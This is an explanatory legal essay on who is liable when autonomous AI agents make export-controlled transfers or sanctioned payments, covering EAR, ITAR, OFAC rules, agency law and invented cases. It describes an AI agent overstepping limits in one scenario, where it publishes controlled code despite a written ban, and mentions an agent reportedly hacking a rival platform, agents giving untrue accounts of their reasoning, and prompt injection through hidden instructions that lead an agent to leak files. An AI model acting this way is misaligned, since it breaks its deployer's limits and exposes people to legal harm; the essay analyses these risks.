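# Who is liable when an autonomous AI agent carries out a legally restricted transfer

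## AI agents, restricted transfers and the parties who could be liable

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to search the web, write and publish code, send email and pay bills. Some of these actions can be restricted transfers, which means sending goods, software, technology or money in a way the law forbids or allows only with a licence. Examples include emailing the design of a missile part to a foreign factory and paying a company on the US Treasury's sanctions list. A person who does this without permission can face a fine and, in serious cases, prison, and their employer can be penalised too. An agent can now make such a transfer while its user is asleep. Congress wrote the main US statutes on these transfers before AI agents existed, and lawyers disagree about how well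 the old rules fit.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of UK and EU regulation, identifies three features that turn the same kind of language model into an agent. First, the user sets a goal, but the AI works out the means and changes them as new information comes in. Second, the AI can use tools and recruit other AI systems. Third, it acts directly on outside systems, starting transactions and making payments itself.

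Reed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. The human user keeps goal autonomy, while the agent gets solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the steps. Most of the legal trouble comes from solution autonomy. A manager who asks an agent for three price quotes has not asked it to send a particular file to any company, but the agent may well do so because suppliers need the file to quote a price.

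The two kinds of software are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. When software only recommends an action, a human is supposed to make the final decision, but Reed and colleagues warn that these people may stop exercising judgment and approve whatever the software suggests. A clerk who approves hundreds of suggested payments a day is formally in charge of each one but probably doesn't check many of them.

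### The parties around an agent

Liability questions mainly involve five parties. The user gives the agent its instructions. The deployer is the person or business that puts the agent to work using the deployer's own accounts, data and permissions. The user is often the deployer's employee, and sometimes the user and deployer are the same. The developer builds the AI model or the agent product. The host runs the servers that the agent uses or that carry its data. The counterparty receives the email, money or code.

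Lawyers do not use "deployer" consistently. Reed and colleagues reserve it for a company in the middle of the supply chain that adapts a developer's model for a particular use. In the EU's AI Act, the developer is a "provider", and "deployer" means the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Contracts and court papers may follow either convention.

The developer trains the model and knows some of its typical failures, but not what a given customer will ask it to do. The deployer decides whether the agent gets a mailbox, a payment account or access to a code repository. The user writes the instruction. A host can usually shut down an account, but may never look at what passes through it. The counterparty controls none of this, and may be innocent or may be the person the law is aimed at. Reed and colleagues conclude that none of the companies and people involved can see or control the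 entire system.

Payments can involve still more companies. Many agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, from a wallet that a specialist firm may operate. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the US firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, determine who controlled a payment by asking who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the signing of each transaction, and who could have blocked it. Those could be four different companies. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, has used its power to block transfers, working with US law enforcement to freeze about $344 million in tokens linked to Iran's central bank.

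### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls require a licence to send listed items or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Their main purpose is to protect national security. The policy section of the export control statute in the U.S. Code targets items that would make a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The same section requires the government to weigh the effect on the US economy before using the controls. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a Congressional Research Service overview, lists weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses) among the items covered.

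Two sets of US regulations contain most of the relevant rules. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence items, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls enforces them. Both cover information as well as hardware, so emailing a drawing can count as an export. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes both frameworks as designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties. The article is about AI models that generate controlled information on demand, but the assumption that the parties are known also becomes less reliable when an agent picks its own recipients.

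Sanctions serve foreign policy by banning dealings with named persons or countries, which cuts them off from money, goods and services. In the US, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them. According to Enzer and colleagues, US persons may not deal, directly or indirectly, with anyone on OFAC's list or with persons in comprehensively sanctioned places such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. They must also freeze and report any property of a blocked person that comes into their hands. Foreigners can break the rules too, for example by causing a US person to commit a violation. A company is also blocked if listed persons own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not on the list.

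Under export controls, an agent would need to work out what a file is and whether it may go to a given country or person. Sanctions depend mostly on who the other party is, which can be hard to discover when the agent has only a crypto wallet address.

The EU and the UK also have both kinds of control. In the EU, common rules apply across the bloc, while national authorities issue most licences and punish violations. In the UK, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation handles financial sanctions. Neither regime was designed for AI agents, and Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) argue in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK needs updated legal frameworks for them.

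### Penalties, prosecutions and private lawsuits

Agencies can impose administrative penalties without a criminal trial. The export control statute in the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Commerce impose one "on a person for each violation by that person". OFAC can penalise people for sanctions violations even if they neither knew of nor intended any wrongdoing. Many such cases end in a settlement. According to a University of Rochester compliance page, ITAR consent agreements often combine a fine with remedial steps and outside monitoring, and can run for several years. The State Department can also bar a violator from the defence trade, which would hurt some firms more than the fine.

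The Justice Department brings criminal charges and must prove a guilty state of mind. The export control statute reserves its criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for individuals, for people who act "willfully". It covers people who commit, attempt, conspire in or aid a violation. Under the emergency powers statute behind most sanctions programmes, prosecutors can now seek an indictment up to ten years after the violation.

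The same conduct can lead to both civil and criminal enforcement. Between 2018 and 2022, a Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, sold to a manufacturer of air defence missiles through nine orders that named a different company as the end user. Extreme Networks missed obvious clues, according to Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Penalizes Extreme Networks $1,529,685* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks OFAC cases. Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, reported that Extreme Networks also reached an agreement with the Justice Department, and that the penalty and the agreement together cost it more than $2.5 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the German company Bosch after it cooperated, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*, but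 Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the Chinese company Huawei.

In a private lawsuit, the plaintiff claims a loss, and any money recovered goes to the plaintiff instead of the government. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes a class action from March 2026 in which investors accused an information technology company of hiding that many of its server sales to China broke export controls. With agents, a dispute between a deployer and the company that sold it the agent is more likely. *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, gives a hypothetical example. A purchasing agent agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers, which exposes its deployer to antitrust scrutiny. The deployer and its AI vendor then argue over who should have prevented the agreement.

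### Rules for persons, acts by software

All of these proceedings need a legal person, a category that includes companies but not AI agents. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), the law firm Gamma Law says the problem is that agents "can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do". Software owns nothing, so a court cannot collect damages from it, and responsibility must fall on a user, developer, operator or other recognised party.

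That alone does not leave a gap, since companies have always used machines that cannot themselves be fined. The harder problem is that the person behind the agent may not know what it did. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of an activity, and that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. They don't think comparing agents to employees solves this. An agent can mistake correlation for causation in ways a person would not, it may tolerate risks that its user would refuse, and its explanation of its own reasoning need not be true. An agent may also sometimes go further than anyone intended. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

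Enzer and colleagues are less troubled. They expect the authorities to ask who authorised the transaction, who controlled it and who benefited, and to care little whether software can be an "agent" in the legal sense. Their prediction seems right for civil sanctions cases, where OFAC does not need to prove knowledge. It is less reassuring for criminal cases, which depend on what some person knew. Reed and colleagues accept that regulators can still hold companies responsible for their AI systems, but question whether human foresight and control can remain the basis for doing so.

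### No enforcement action so far

No public enforcement action appears to have concerned a restricted transfer by an AI agent. On July 7, 2026, Enzer and colleagues urged companies to build controls "before the first enforcement action". The prominent cases since then involve failings by people and by ordinary software. In October, for example, Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a Californian freight forwarder, agreed to pay OFAC $175,015 for arranging the shipment of a machine without recognising that the Chinese supplier was under sanctions (Mr. Sanctions, *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015*, 2026).

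The nearest thing to a precedent is probably the Bank of America settlement of the same month, which Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) describes in detail. In 2021 the bank automated how it routes payments abroad. Its software picked intermediary banks from an outside vendor's directory, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that directory included banks that OFAC had blocked. The bank screened the payments, but analysts wrongly cleared some alerts, and a suppression rule automatically released other payments because their alerts matched ones an analyst had dismissed before. In total, 403 payments worth about $14.3 million went to or through blocked banks. The bank paid the settlement even though software had chosen many of the routes and released some of the payments. The comparison is limited because the bank's software followed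 fixed rules that people had written, whereas an agent picks its own steps. The case also settled, so no court tested the reasoning.

In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them, as Techdirt reported. Those controls restricted who could use the models and did not concern anything an agent had sent, so they are not a counterexample.

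The absence of cases is weak evidence that agents have made no such transfers, because enforcement comes years after the conduct. OFAC penalised Extreme Networks in 2026, for example, for sales that ended in 2022. A violation by an agent this year might not surface until the end of the decade. Penalties may be higher by then. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, finds that export control fines are rising while government training for companies has slowed.

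### Three example cases

There is no real case to work from, so the three cases here are invented. All the deployers are US companies, and none has a licence.

**The drawing.** A procurement manager at an engineering firm in Ohio tells the firm's agent to get quotes for a pump part by Friday. The agent has access to the company mailbox and the design folder. It finds six machine shops, one of them in Shenzhen, China, and emails each the drawing so that they can work out a price. The drawing contains technology on the Commerce Department's control list, and sending it to China requires a licence. A notice in the corner of the drawing states that it is export-controlled. The agent opened the file before attaching it. The manager learns of the email two days later, when the Chinese shop's quote arrives. (If the part belonged to a military aircraft, ITAR would probably apply instead of the EAR.)

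Suppose an online retailer uses a purchasing agent to pay for photo editing. The finance director funds a stablecoin wallet and tells the agent to settle invoices that match completed work. The agent may spend up to $1,000 at a time, with no limit on the total. Over ten weeks it pays one supplier 400 invoices of $500, or $200,000. The supplier's trading name appears on no list, but its wallet belongs to a blocked person, and OFAC published the wallet's address a month before the first payment. Nobody checks the address. The supplier does the work, and the photos are fine. Limits of this kind exist in actual products. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the spending controls Cloudflare announced for agents apply to single payments, not to sequences of payments.

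An engineer at a maker of thermal cameras tells a coding agent to fix a failing build (the automated process that assembles and tests a program) and goes home. The build fails because the server cannot reach a private module of image-processing code, which is on the Commerce Department's control list. At 2 a.m. the agent copies the module to a new public repository, where the server can fetch it, and the build passes. The company's written instructions forbid the agent to publish company code, but its account has permission to create public repositories. The engineer deletes the copy at 9 a.m. By then the hosting service has logged 23 downloads, 11 from outside the United States.

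| | The drawing | The payments | The publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Procurement manager | Finance director | Software engineer |
| Deployer | Engineering firm | Online retailer | Camera maker |
| Developer | AI company that sells the agent directly | Software vendor that built the agent on another company's model | Publisher of a free model that the camera maker runs on its own servers |
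| Host | Email provider | Wallet provider | Code-hosting service |
| Counterparty | Machine shop in Shenzhen | Blocked person behind the supplier | Anyone who downloaded the code |
| Available warning | Notice on the drawing | Wallet address on OFAC's public list | Written ban on publishing |

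## When an agent's act counts as an export or a prohibited dealing

Liability for the drawing, the payments or the published code depends first on whether the agent did something the law restricts. For the drawing and the published code, a handful of definitions in the EAR and ITAR determine this. Most of these definitions don't mention who or what performs the act, so an agent's act can meet them as easily as a clerk's can. The hard cases mostly concern whether technology has reached a foreign person and whether it has become public.

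### Exports, re-exports and releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines an export under the EAR as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. Items include machines, software and technology, which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A transfer can count as an export even if nobody pays for it, and the definition does not depend on intent. Exporting isn't illegal in itself, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

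A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the German branch of a US company emails a controlled US drawing to a supplier in India, the EAR still apply, because they cover US-origin items wherever they are. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, such as when a Shenzhen machine shop passes such a drawing to the factory next door.

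Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. This is called a deemed export, and its destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or learns it in a spoken or written exchange. "Foreign person" covers most people who are not US citizens or permanent residents, as well as companies incorporated outside the US. Suppose the Ohio engineering firm lets all its staff ask its agent questions, and a Chinese engineer on a work visa asks for the tolerances on the pump part. If the agent answers from the controlled drawing, the answer counts as an export to China.

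The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) have nearly the same structure, but use "technical data" for technology and "retransfer" for in-country transfer. Their deemed export rule is stricter because it counts every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship. A release to a Canadian who gave up Iranian citizenship decades ago is therefore also an export to Iran, which an agent would miss if it checked only the person's current passport.

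The ITAR also control defence services, such as helping a foreign person design, repair or use a weapon. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a US person who uses an AI system to help a foreigner develop a better weapon needs authorisation even if the AI technology itself is not export-controlled. The EAR contain similar limits on support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, which apply even when the technology is public. An agent that gives such help can therefore cause a violation without exporting any controlled item.

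The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, defines export more broadly than the EAR in one respect. It covers sending software or technology electronically out of the EU's customs territory, and also making them available electronically to people outside it. The EAR treat making something available as an export only for certain encryption software, and only if the person offering it doesn't take adequate precautions. So if an agent puts a controlled file on a server that foreign customers can reach, the export under the EU rule seems to happen as soon as they can access the file, while under the EAR somebody abroad generally has to receive it. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export, though, so the Chinese engineer's question would be less of a problem in Munich than in Ohio.

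### Public information and encrypted data

Both US regimes exclude information that is already public, but they define "public" differently. Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish it. The exceptions are some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

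Under ITAR, information enters the public domain only through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and university research that is ordinarily published. The list does not include posting on the internet, and the closest item is public release in any form after approval by the relevant government agency. CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, an unofficial copy of the regulations checked in February 2026, has the same text as the 2022 version.

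Another exclusion covers encrypted data. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export under the EAR if four conditions hold:

- The data stays encrypted all the way from the originator to the recipient.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective.
- No third party has the means to decrypt the data.
- The sender does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

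The State Department created a matching exclusion for ITAR through an interim rule in the Federal Register (2019). The June 2026 text of eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* also requires the data's recipient to be the originator, a US person in the United States or someone with authorisation.

The encryption exclusion works well for a company that keeps backups abroad, but less well for agents, because a language model has to read a file in plain text to do anything with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) allows a company to decrypt and re-encrypt data inside its own "security boundary", which must lie within one country, provided nobody outside the boundary can read the data. An agent that runs on the company's own US servers fits this description. If the agent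 passes the file to a model hosted by another company, the host probably counts as a third party with access to readable text, in which case the first company loses the exclusion.

### Sending files, storing them and calling tools abroad

Emailing the drawing to Shenzhen was an export of controlled technology to China under the EAR, and the agent had no licence. It was an export even though the manager didn't know about the email and the agent was only seeking a price. Encryption would not have helped, since the shop had to read the drawing to quote for the part. If the other five shops are in the United States, sending them the drawing is not an export, but if a foreign employee at one of them studies it, that may be a deemed export. If the part had belonged to a military aircraft, the email to Shenzhen would have been both an export of technical data and a defence service, because the ITAR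 define defence services to include furnishing technical data to foreign persons.

Storing a file on a foreign server is also a transmission out of the country. If an agent saves an unencrypted controlled file to a server in Ireland, that is an export even if nobody there opens it.

An agent can also export technology by calling a foreign tool. If it needs a specification in German and pastes a controlled paragraph into a translation service or AI model running in Singapore, it has sent technology to Singapore. The user is less likely to notice this, because they see only the translation and may never learn where it was produced. Agents that choose their own tools could do this many times a day.

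The ITAR also cover passwords and decryption keys, known as access information. Using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release, and the release is an export even if no foreign person sees the data. An agent that logs in to its own company's server in Ireland and decrypts a missile drawing there to summarise it has made an export.

Under the EAR, any act that causes a release to someone, by password or otherwise, needs the same authorisation as an export to that person. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that the person who uses the password causes the release, even without knowing that the material is controlled. In its example, a hacker who breaks into a database is responsible for the release, and the unwitting victim is not. Handing over a password requires authorisation only if the person knows that an unauthorised release would result.

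It isn't clear how this reasoning applies when an attacker tricks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or email that may lead it to send the attacker files. The attacker caused the release, much as a hacker does. But the company's own software sent the files, using access the company had given it, which looks more like a careless email than a break-in. The Bureau wrote its example before agents like this existed, and it seems free to adopt either comparison.

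### Whether software can receive a release

A release requires a foreign person to receive the technology. The State Department defines a person as a human being, a company or another organisation, and software is none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that inspection must actually reveal technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. So there is probably no release when a US firm's agent reads a controlled file on a US server. The same is probably true if the model belongs to a US vendor that employs foreign engineers, at least until one of them looks at the data.

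Handing data to another party's agent is riskier. Suppose the Ohio firm's agent sends the drawing to a Chinese manufacturer's purchasing agent during a negotiation, and both agents run on servers in Virginia. The manufacturer is itself a foreign person, and its software received the drawing on its behalf, even though nothing has left the country and no human at the manufacturer has read the messages yet.

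The safer reading is that delivering a controlled drawing to a foreign company's system is a deemed export even if no person has seen the drawing, though there appears to be no published decision on the point. The delivery is arguably not a release, because the drawing has been revealed to nobody. But the EAR definition of a deemed export covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person, and the Bureau kept the second phrase in 2016 because it regards releases as only one kind of transfer. The delivery fits that phrase quite naturally. It would also be odd if a company could receive controlled drawings for months without consequence as long as its staff left the reading to software.

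### The published code

In the publication case, the agent's mistake may have ended the controls on the code. The agent put the camera maker's module on a website where anybody could copy it. That looks like publishing, and published software is outside the EAR. On this reading, the 11 foreign downloads were not exports of anything the EAR cover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security knew about this problem in 2016. One commenter pointed out that the wording suggested a company could end controls on its technology by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum posting time. The Bureau kept the wording and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. It also explained that copyrighted technology can still count as published. So the missing open-source licence probably doesn't matter, and deleting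 the copy after seven hours may not reverse its published status.

The camera maker should be wary of relying on this. A third commenter observed that the definition does not seem to address information posted by someone other than the rightful owner. The Bureau agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. Here the company owned both the code and the account, but it had forbidden the agent to publish. To argue that the owner published the module, the company would have to claim as its own an act it had prohibited. Whether the act is attributed to the company is a question of agency law.

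The order of export and publication could also matter. If the code-hosting service keeps its servers abroad, the same step that made the module public also sent it out of the United States, and the Bureau could argue that the export came first.

The result would differ for other kinds of code. If the module were controlled encryption software, making it available to people abroad would itself be an export, unless the camera maker had met the separate conditions for public encryption code. If it were ITAR technical data, posting it without approval would probably be a violation, and the data would stay controlled. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a proposed rule, took that position and described the requirement to get approval before publishing as "not new". State did not carry the proposal's public-domain wording into its 2022 text, which weakens it as authority.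 Thirty commenters on Commerce's parallel rule had objected to a part of State's definition that Commerce's lacked. But the list of public-domain channels that State kept still refers to approval, so the Department can reach the same conclusion without the extra wording.

The best-known dispute about posting controlled files involves Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that put files for 3D-printing a pistol on its website. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them down because it might have released technical data without authorisation. It complied and later sued, partly on free speech grounds. In 2016 a divided federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the restrictions were lawful. It reasoned that files posted in the meantime would stay online for good, so a wrong decision would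 harm the government permanently, while the plaintiffs' loss would be temporary.

The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle struck down the arrangement in 2019. The following year the government moved many firearms from ITAR to the EAR. Under the EAR's ordinary rule, publishing the files would have removed them from control, so Commerce added the exception for gun-making files that are ready to load into a machine.

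This history is only a limited precedent for the camera maker. No court held that an unauthorised posting becomes lawful once the material is public, and the Fifth Circuit treated the permanence of a posting as a reason to prevent it. But the 2020 exception supports the camera maker's argument, because Commerce would not have needed a special rule for gun files if controlled technology normally stayed controlled after someone posted it. The text of the EAR seems to favour the camera maker, though the policy behind export controls clearly does not. A company in this position would be unwise to treat that reading of the text as settled.

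### Dealings with blocked persons

Sanctions law has no equivalent of release, and a prohibited dealing need not cross a border. An order that blocks a person's property typically provides that it may not be "transferred, paid, exported, withdrawn, or otherwise dealt in", as in Executive Order 14024, the main 2021 order on Russia. The ban includes providing funds, goods or services to the blocked person or for their benefit, and receiving any from them. OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and interests that depend on future events, so an agent that accepts a blocked supplier's offer may have made a prohibited dealing before any money moves.

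In the payments case, the retailer's agent breaks the rule both by sending money to a blocked person and by receiving photo editing in return. The trading name doesn't change this, because the ban applies to the person behind the wallet. It also doesn't matter that the work was real and the price fair.

Sanctions law has an exception for information, but it would probably not protect the retailer. The Berman Amendment, passed in 1988, bars the government from using its emergency economic powers to restrict trade in "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares it to the EAR exclusion for published software. OFAC applies the exception to materials that already exist, and its Iran regulations expressly exclude "alteration or enhancement" of those materials from the exception. The exception might cover buying finished photographs from the supplier,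 but it would not cover paying the supplier to edit the retailer's own.

Sanctions can also apply to the supply of AI itself more easily than export controls can. OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, so a company that runs an agent for a sanctioned customer may be providing a prohibited service even if the agent never reveals controlled technology.

### When generated text or code is controlled

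A model can also generate controlled material that did not exist before. According to the article in Just Security, export controls apply to such outputs because the definitions depend on what information is for, not on who or what produced it. ITAR technical data is information required to design, make, operate or repair a defence article, in forms that include drawings, plans and instructions. The EAR definition of technology works in a similar way. General scientific and engineering principles taught in schools are not technical data, so a model can explain how radar works without producing technical data. That exclusion would not cover a detailed design for a particular military radar component.

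The article also reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote it. They worked with an ITAR expert who used to work for the State Department, analysing which items ITAR covers. The team questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the US Munitions List, the official list of defence items. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The researchers asked plain questions and did not use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They have not disclosed the categories, to avoid helping anyone evade the rules.

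The researchers present this as a proof of concept. They did not measure how often the models gave such answers or build anything to check whether the information was right. Accuracy could matter legally, since it is hard to see how a design that cannot work is "required" to make a weapon. But current models are considerably more capable than the ones tested, so the finding that models can produce such data is probably more secure now.

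The article gives several reasons why the exclusion for public information often won't cover what a model writes, even though much of its training data comes from the open internet. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. Some training data was public by the EAR's definition but never passed through one of ITAR's listed channels. And an answer to one user's prompt is not itself a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

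These rules do not prohibit generating controlled material. If a US engineer in Ohio asks an agent for a controlled design and keeps it in the office, there is no export. But the file may carry no warning that it is controlled, and a second agent may then attach it to an email. If the engineer is instead a foreign national, the agent's answer may itself be a deemed export. Just Security points out that AI companies face this risk with their own staff, who may use internal models that are more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards.

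The EAR's deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. An agent may therefore be allowed to give a foreign colleague in the US a finished program but not its source code. This distinction does not apply if the agent sends the program abroad.

### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

The dispute over access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models raised the question of release in a more extreme form. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate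 foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Commerce relied on its statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on an EAR provision about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. On its face, neither authority gives a reason to extend the licence requirement to someone like a Canadian accountant.

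The main legal difficulty was whether letting someone use a model over the internet releases it. The user gets answers to prompts, but the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Commerce did not publish its reasoning, but the Harvard Law Review essay suggests an argument it could have made. A group of users can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving users access begins to look like releasing the model gradually.

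The essay finds this unconvincing, and the existing text seems to support the essay. The Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Object code is a close comparison, because the EAR leave it out of the deemed export rule even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

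Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answers. The Law Reform Institute's article uses the same reasoning, which is probably the stronger basis for controlling what models give to foreigners. But it fits the June letter badly, because the letter named the two models, did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make, and covered answers that did not yet exist.

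The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software, on the grounds that the models were already widely available. This argument looks weaker than the rest of the essay, because Anthropic let people use the models but never let them copy the weights. If using a model does not reveal it in the way that counts as a release, it is hard to argue that the same use has made it public.

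No court ruled on these questions. On June 23 Legion Legaltech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that the letter exceeded Commerce's powers and that the models' outputs were protected informational materials. Three days later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the letter, well before the end of the 60 days the government normally has to answer a lawsuit. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Courts rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the suit probably became moot before it could set a precedent.

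Commerce has not conceded the legal point. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter as based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He also told members that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Businesses that offer agents to foreign customers therefore have to consider two possible rules. If access is not a release, only the files and answers that an agent delivers can be exports. If access is a release, a letter like the one in June would require a licence for every session with a foreign user, even if the agent only booked a flight.

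## Agency law: whether an AI agent's acts are its user's acts

Penalties fall only on legal persons, so the software's act has to be connected to one. Under agency law, one person's act can count as another's. Judges developed this law for human beings, in disputes about servants, sales representatives and employees. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, even though agency law seems the obvious place to start.

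### Why software is not a legal agent

US courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It isn't legislation. Section 1.01, in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a relationship of trust between two persons, in which the principal shows that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees.

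An AI agent meets part of this definition. The Ohio engineering firm's agent works on the firm's behalf, and the firm can give it new instructions or switch it off. Consent is harder to establish. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human. They also point out that agency law controls agents partly through penalties. A human agent who exceeds their authority can lose pay, owe damages or become personally liable on a contract, but the threat of these penalties does not deter a program.

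Section 1.04 excludes software more directly. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that only a "person" can be a principal or an agent, and that the term covers human beings, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe duties. Software is excluded because it has no rights or duties, not because it has no mind, since a corporation has no mind and can still be an agent. The official comment on the section classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and treats animals and inanimate objects the same way.

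The comment describes programs "at present", and its drafters seem to have had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions. Powell uses this wording to argue that the law should recognise systems that can handle unexpected events as persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. Kolt also suggests reconciling the competing views by treating agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine to more autonomous systems.

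If an AI agent is an instrument, its acts should count as the acts of the person using it. But the comment leaves open who "uses" an agent when a firm installs it and a manager types the instruction. It is also unclear how this applies when an instrument does something nobody chose. For example, a driver whose brakes fail does not choose to hit the car in front, and whether the driver is liable depends on whether the relevant rule requires fault.

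### What agency law would yield by analogy

Courts could still borrow from agency law even if AI agents fall outside its definition. Four of its doctrines matter most here.

An agent has **actual authority** to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done, even if the principal hasn't spelled out each step. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and asks for delivery 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but the choice was reasonable in the circumstances, so the assistant probably had authority to make it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent asked to get quotes has implied authority to email suppliers and attach what they need.

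The test depends on what the agent reasonably believed, but it isn't clear that software believes anything. A court would probably ask instead what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. Under section 2.02 (reproduced in Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks), that person must interpret the instructions in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of. An AI agent that has opened a file containing a warning arguably has notice of the warning.

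**Apparent authority** exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent is authorized to act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal did. A supplier that receives an order from a company's official mailbox may be able to hold the company to it, even if the company had privately forbidden the agent to buy. Without this rule, as Desai and Riedl explain, principals could keep profitable deals and disown bad ones. The doctrine is little help to a regulator, because the Commerce Department did not rely on the email to Shenzhen.

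Under **ratification**, a person can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, by saying so or by acting as if they had agreed to it. They must know the important facts when they do this. The law then generally treats the act as authorised from the start. If the procurement manager learns how the Shenzhen shop got the drawing and orders the part from it anyway, the firm has probably ratified the email. The firm has not ratified it if it asks the shop to delete the drawing and tells the Commerce Department.

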